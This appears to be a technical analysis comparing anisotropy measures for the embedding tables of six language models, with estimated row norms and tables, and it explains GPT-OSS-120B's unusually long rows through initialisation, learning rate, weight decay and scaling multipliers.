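The correlation between untied embedding tables may be low because some rows stay close to their random starting values, which are unrelated across separate models. Lopardo and colleagues found such rows in OLMo. The tables do have some structure, since the comparison of neighbour weights showed that most tokens are also placed similarly within the embedding tables of Llama 3. But neighbours are a tiny fraction of all pairs, so a correlation over 20,000 random tokens mostly reflects unrelated pairs.

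Gemma 2 was again the exception. Its three models all tie their input and output embeddings and share a tokenizer, yet their tables correlated only weakly, and a separate test of how many dimensions each token's neighbourhood fills also found little agreement. Lee and colleagues did not explain this, as little is known about how Google trained each model. In Gemma 2, ε also falls from 0.398 to 0.090 between neighbouring sizes, so measurements of one model do not reliably predict those of the others.

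## Why the mean-vector norm and the cosine rank models differently

GPT-OSS-120B has a mean-vector norm ten times that of SmolLM2-135M (21.99 against 2.18), but its raw pairwise cosine is a ninth as large (0.05 against 0.45). The two measures rank the models' anisotropy in opposite order because the mean-vector norm also depends on the length of the embedding rows. *Kronecker Embeddings* doesn't report row norms, but dividing each model's mean-vector norm by the square root of its cosine gives an estimate of its average row norm, if row length and direction are unrelated.

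### Estimating the row norms

The last three columns below are estimates. The relative mean norm is the square root of the cosine. The fifth column shows how much each estimate could change because *Kronecker Embeddings* rounds its figures to two decimals.

| Model | Mean-vector norm | Raw pairwise cosine | Average row norm | Range from rounding | Relative mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 3.2–3.3 | 0.67 |
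| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.00–1.13 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 | 94–104 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 1.2–1.6 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.0–3.6 | 0.10 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks first by mean-vector norm but fourth once row length is divided out. Its mean vector is 63 times as long as Llama-3.2-1B's because its rows are about 101 times as long, although its shared direction is only about 0.62 times as strong. The 60-fold gap in *Kronecker Embeddings* therefore comes from the scale of the rows, and Llama-3.2-1B would have the longer mean vector if the rows of both tables had the same length.

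Differences in row length affect the mean-vector norm more than differences in cosine do, partly because the norm scales with the square root of the cosine. The cosine varies 45-fold across the six tables, but its square root varies only about sevenfold, while row length varies about a hundredfold. The rank correlation between the two published measures is 0.6 for all six models and 0.9 without GPT-OSS-120B. The only pair they still rank differently is DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B, and here too the model with the longer mean vector has the longer rows.

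Rounding matters mainly for the small cosines. DeepSeek's 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 before rounding, which changes the estimated row norm by a factor of 1.8. For GPT-OSS-120B, the estimate ranges only from 94 to 104. Rounding alone cannot reverse the order of GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-1B, but the true gap between them could be almost zero.

### Checking the estimate for GPT-OSS

Some row lengths in GPT-OSS are public, and they appear to come from the 120B model. The longest rows for English tokens are those of " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "ocode" (235.1). The longest row for a token with non-ASCII characters, an Abkhaz word, measures 213.8. The roughly 936 unused rows are much shorter, with lengths of about 2.

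These figures give the extremes but not the average. The average row norm is at least 21.99, the norm of the mean vector, because the mean of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length. It is at most about 247 if the lists include the longest row in the table. The estimate of 98 lies within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The lower limit is still enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B's rows are unusually long, because it is nearly seven times the estimated average row norm of SmolLM2, whose rows are the second longest of the six models.

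The estimate of 98 for the average row norm is more likely too high than too low. The square of the relative mean norm is an average cosine that gives long rows more weight, and the longest rows of GPT-OSS have higher cosines with one another than rows in general. If the weighted average is above the published 0.05, the average row norm is below 98. A weighted average of 0.07 would give a norm of 83, and one of 0.13 would give 61.

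Such a link between length and direction could shift GPT-OSS-120B slightly in the ranking. It would pass Gemma-3-1B at a weighted average of about 0.06, but it would need 0.13 to reach Llama-3.2-1B and 0.45, nine times the unweighted figure, to reach SmolLM2. The other five tables may have similar links, positive or negative, since Quemy found that long rows belong to common tokens in some models and to rare ones in others. The third and fourth places are therefore uncertain, but SmolLM2's first place is fairly safe.

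The long rows of GPT-OSS also lie far from the mean vector, but this follows from their length. A row of length 200 must be at least 178 away from a mean vector of length 22, whatever its direction. Distance from the mean depends on scale, as the mean-vector norm does, so it provides no further evidence about direction.

Unused rows in the embedding table could also make the two measures rank models differently. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes under-trained tokens in various models, but in GPT-OSS-120B the rows with small norms make up only 0.47% of the table. Leaving them out would raise the estimated average row norm from 98.3 to 98.8 and, if they point in random directions, the cosine from 0.050 to 0.0505.

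### Tying, vocabulary size and training length

GPT-OSS-120B's cosine is only 0.05. It would be high if weight tying, a large vocabulary and long training had pulled the model's rows together, as *Kronecker Embeddings* suggests. The main thing to explain is the length of the rows, which a common pull does not account for.

Tying is ruled out because the model is untied, and the other two reasons, vocabulary size and training length, also fail on their own. Gemma-3-1B has a larger vocabulary (262,144 rows against 201,088), and its mean vector is 0.26 long. Qwen3-32B trained on about 36 trillion tokens and has the shortest mean vector of the six. Comparing the two GPT-OSS models also tests the effect of training length, at least on the directions of the rows. OpenAI reports that the 20B model needed almost ten times fewer GPU hours than the 120B model. Their embedding tables have the same shape,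 but Guha's combined measure of average cosine and scatter is higher for the 20B model (0.281 against 0.230).

GPT-OSS-120B's average cosine of 0.05 is still far above chance for an untied embedding table. Guha notes that the cosines in trained tables tend to centre slightly above zero, and suggests that models avoid negative similarities because these are harder for the attention layers' projections to handle. A simpler reason for the positive shift is that the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean of the normalised vectors, so it cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.000005 for this table. Any direction the vectors share, whatever its origin, can only raise the average.

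*Kronecker Embeddings* attributes SmolLM2's high cosine to limited training. This is unlikely because untrained embedding tables start with a cosine near zero. SmolLM2 also saw more training data for its size than several other models, with about 15,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,000 for Gemma-3-1B, 1,100 for Qwen3-32B and 22 for DeepSeek-V3-Base (all estimates from the published totals).

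Tokens per parameter may be the wrong unit for an embedding table, because each row mostly represents one token. SmolLM2 was trained on about 41 million tokens per vocabulary row, fewer than DeepSeek-V3-Base with 114 million. But Gemma-3-1B, which like SmolLM2 is small and has tied embeddings, was trained on only about 8 million per row, the fewest of the six models, and its cosine is a low 0.06. SmolLM2 is not the least trained of the six by either measure.

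SmolLM2's table also moved far from its starting values. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face sets the standard deviation of the initial entries to 0.0417 (1/24). With 576 entries per row, each row starts with a length of about 1, and the mean vector with a length of about 0.0045. By the end of training, the rows had grown about threefold and the mean vector nearly 500-fold. With the shared direction removed, the typical row was still 2.4 long. The starting and final row lengths are estimates. This growth fits extensive training better than limited training, although Gemma-3-1B's low cosine after the same number of tokens suggests that training length alone is not the cause.

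### What sets the length of a row

A wide table has larger row norms than a narrow one with entries of the same size. Dividing each estimated row norm by the square root of the table's width gives the size of a typical entry, which makes the tables easier to compare.

| Model | Width | Typical entry (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | 1.8 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 0.031 |
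| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 7,168 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.019 |

Four of the six tables have typical entries between 0.019 and 0.031, close to the usual starting value of 0.02 for GPT-style tables. SmolLM2's entries are about five times as large, and its table started at twice the usual value. GPT-OSS-120B's entries are about 60 times as large as those of the third-ranked table.

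After initialisation, the learning rate and the number of steps have the most influence. Adam moves an entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is, so an embedding table can keep growing even when the model has little left to learn. *Kronecker Embeddings* logged this growth in a 138-million-parameter model with weight tying, trained for about 10,000 steps on synthetic English text.

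| Step | Standard deviation of the table's entries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2,000 | 0.0226 |
| 4,000 | 0.0246 |
| 6,000 | 0.0257 |
| 8,000 | 0.0261 |
| 9,990 | 0.0261 |

For rows of 768 entries, this means the length grows from about 0.55 to 0.72. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes the growth as a table climbing from its small starting values to a useful scale. The log fits a simpler account equally well, in which steps accumulate while the learning rate is high and add almost nothing once it nears its minimum. If the steps are unrelated to the starting values, their squares add, so training contributed about 0.017 to the typical entry, less than the initial 0.020. One short run is not enough to tell which account is right.

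Weight decay counteracts this growth. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that training for the earlier OLMo models multiplied every parameter by (1 − 0.1 × the learning rate) at each step. This shrank the token embeddings too much, leaving very short rows. The developers turned off weight decay for the OLMo 2 embedding table, and the row norms then settled at what they considered a healthy level.

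A rough calculation shows where the two forces balance. Suppose each step moves an entry by about the learning rate η, in a direction unrelated to its current value, and weight decay shrinks it by a fraction ηλ. The squared entry then gains η² per step and loses 2ηλ times its own size, so growth stops when

typical entry ≈ √(η / 2λ).

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, the predicted entry size is 0.045, and with a tenth of that learning rate it is 0.014. Most of the tables above have entries in or near this range. Rows for rare tokens should end up shorter, because they receive fewer updates but the same decay. In OLMoE, which used a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, Liu and colleagues measured row lengths between 0.11 and 0.60 for tokens that occurred in a sample of the training text. The rows of 250 tokens that never occurred had shrunk to a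 length of about 0.0000000000034.

The balance point falls with the learning rate, so the length of a row depends on when training stops. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which logged parameter norms throughout a training run of 80,957 steps, shows the norm of the unembedding table peaking after about 100 billion tokens and then declining under weight decay. An additional penalty kept the scale of the scores flat during this time. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore have mean vectors of different lengths even if the directions of their rows have hardly changed.

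A model's code can also change the scale after the lookup. Gemma models multiply each row by the square root of the width before passing it to the first layer, which for Gemma-3-1B is a factor of about 34. Short rows keep the scores moderate when the same table is used at the output, and the multiplier restores a larger scale at the input. T5 does the reverse, with long rows and a small multiplier at the output. At the input to the first layer, Gemma-3-1B's mean vector has a norm of 8.8 instead of 0.26, which moves it past SmolLM2 into second place behind GPT-OSS-120B. Although the embedding tables are unchanged, the gap between first and second place shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold.

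Models tolerate such differences because of their normalisation layers. GPT-OSS rescales the running vector to a standard size before each attention and expert block, as OpenAI's model card describes, so multiplying an embedding row by a constant does not change the input to the first block. Each block then adds its output to the unnormalised running vector. If a developer multiplied the embedding table and the output weights of every block by 10, the running vector would be ten times as long, every normalisation would remove the factor, and the predictions would stay the same. An untied model's mean-vector norm can therefore take almost any value without changing the model's predictions. This rescaling also leaves the cosine and the relative mean norm unchanged.

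Multiplying the table alone does matter. Suppose the first block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the token's row. This turns the running vector by about 6 degrees if the row is 98 long and by about 84 degrees if it is 1 long. Long rows therefore preserve the token's identity through more layers, unless the blocks learn to produce larger outputs. Scale also affects training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* points out that the gradient passing back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the length of the layer's input. In early layers this length is essentially the row norm, so very short rows cause large gradients, which is why the developers stopped shrinking them.

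One experiment suggests that models don't need rows of different lengths. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares free row lengths with rows held at length 1 during training, in a model with 181 million parameters trained on 25 billion tokens. The fixed-length rows did at least as well, and their relative updates were better behaved. When every row has length 1, the mean-vector norm and the square root of the cosine are almost equal, so the two measures can't rank models differently.

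### Where GPT-OSS's scale could come from

The unused rows of GPT-OSS-120B give a clue to how the long ones arose. In an untied table, only weight decay changes these rows during training, and it can only shorten them. If the 936 short rows are about 2 long now, they must have started at least that long, so their entries had a standard deviation of at least 0.037.

The configuration code for GPT-OSS on Hugging Face contains an initial standard deviation of 0.02, which would give embedding rows of length 1.07. That setting is a library default that only takes effect when someone creates a new model from scratch, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI initialised the model.

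The rows of GPT-OSS-120B may have started out much longer. OpenAI trained the model in PyTorch, which by default fills a new embedding table with entries of standard deviation 1. Rows would then start with a length of 54, and weight decay would have shrunk the unused ones 27-fold, to about 2. Large starting values largely explain T5's long rows, but they cannot directly explain those of GPT-OSS-120B. Weight decay normally shrinks every row by the same factor, so what remains of the starting vector in a trained row would also be only about 2 long. If the estimate of 98 is right, nearly all of a typical row's length comes from updates during training.

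Those updates were very large. They moved a typical entry by about 1.8, around 110 times as far as in the logged 138-million-parameter run. At OLMoE's peak learning rate of 0.0004, an entry would need about 4,600 steps in the same direction to travel that far. If successive steps were unrelated, it would need about 21 million. By the balance formula, entries of 1.8 would require a learning rate nearly seven times as large as the weight decay, while in OLMoE the weight decay was 250 times as large as the learning rate. (All of these are estimates for an optimiser like Adam.)

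A separate, much higher learning rate for the embedding table could have produced GPT-OSS-120B's large embeddings. So could a multiplier like Gemma's, if OpenAI's training code applied it to each row and the released file already includes it. Dividing the table by √2,880, or about 54, gives typical rows 1.8 long, entries of about 0.034 and a mean vector 0.41 long, all of which would be in line with the figures for Gemma, DeepSeek and Llama. The multiplier would also fit the unused rows, which could have started with entries of 0.02 and shrunk about 29-fold through weight decay.

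The fit is suggestive, but a range of other multipliers would fit about as well, and so would a higher learning rate. If there was a multiplier, it is no longer a separate step in the released model. Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a set of teaching slides on the implementation, shows the embedding going straight into the first block's normalisation. OpenAI's model card describes the architecture, data and hardware, but its sections on architecture and pre-training do not mention the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay or the initialisation of the embedding table.

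Post-training, when OpenAI taught the model to reason and use tools, may explain some of the differences between rows. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and code may have lengthened the rows for words such as "Moreover", " thereby" and " logic". It is unlikely to explain the Abkhaz and Chinese rows, which are nearly as long but whose tokens would rarely appear in coding exercises. It also doesn't explain why the average row is so much longer than in the other five models.
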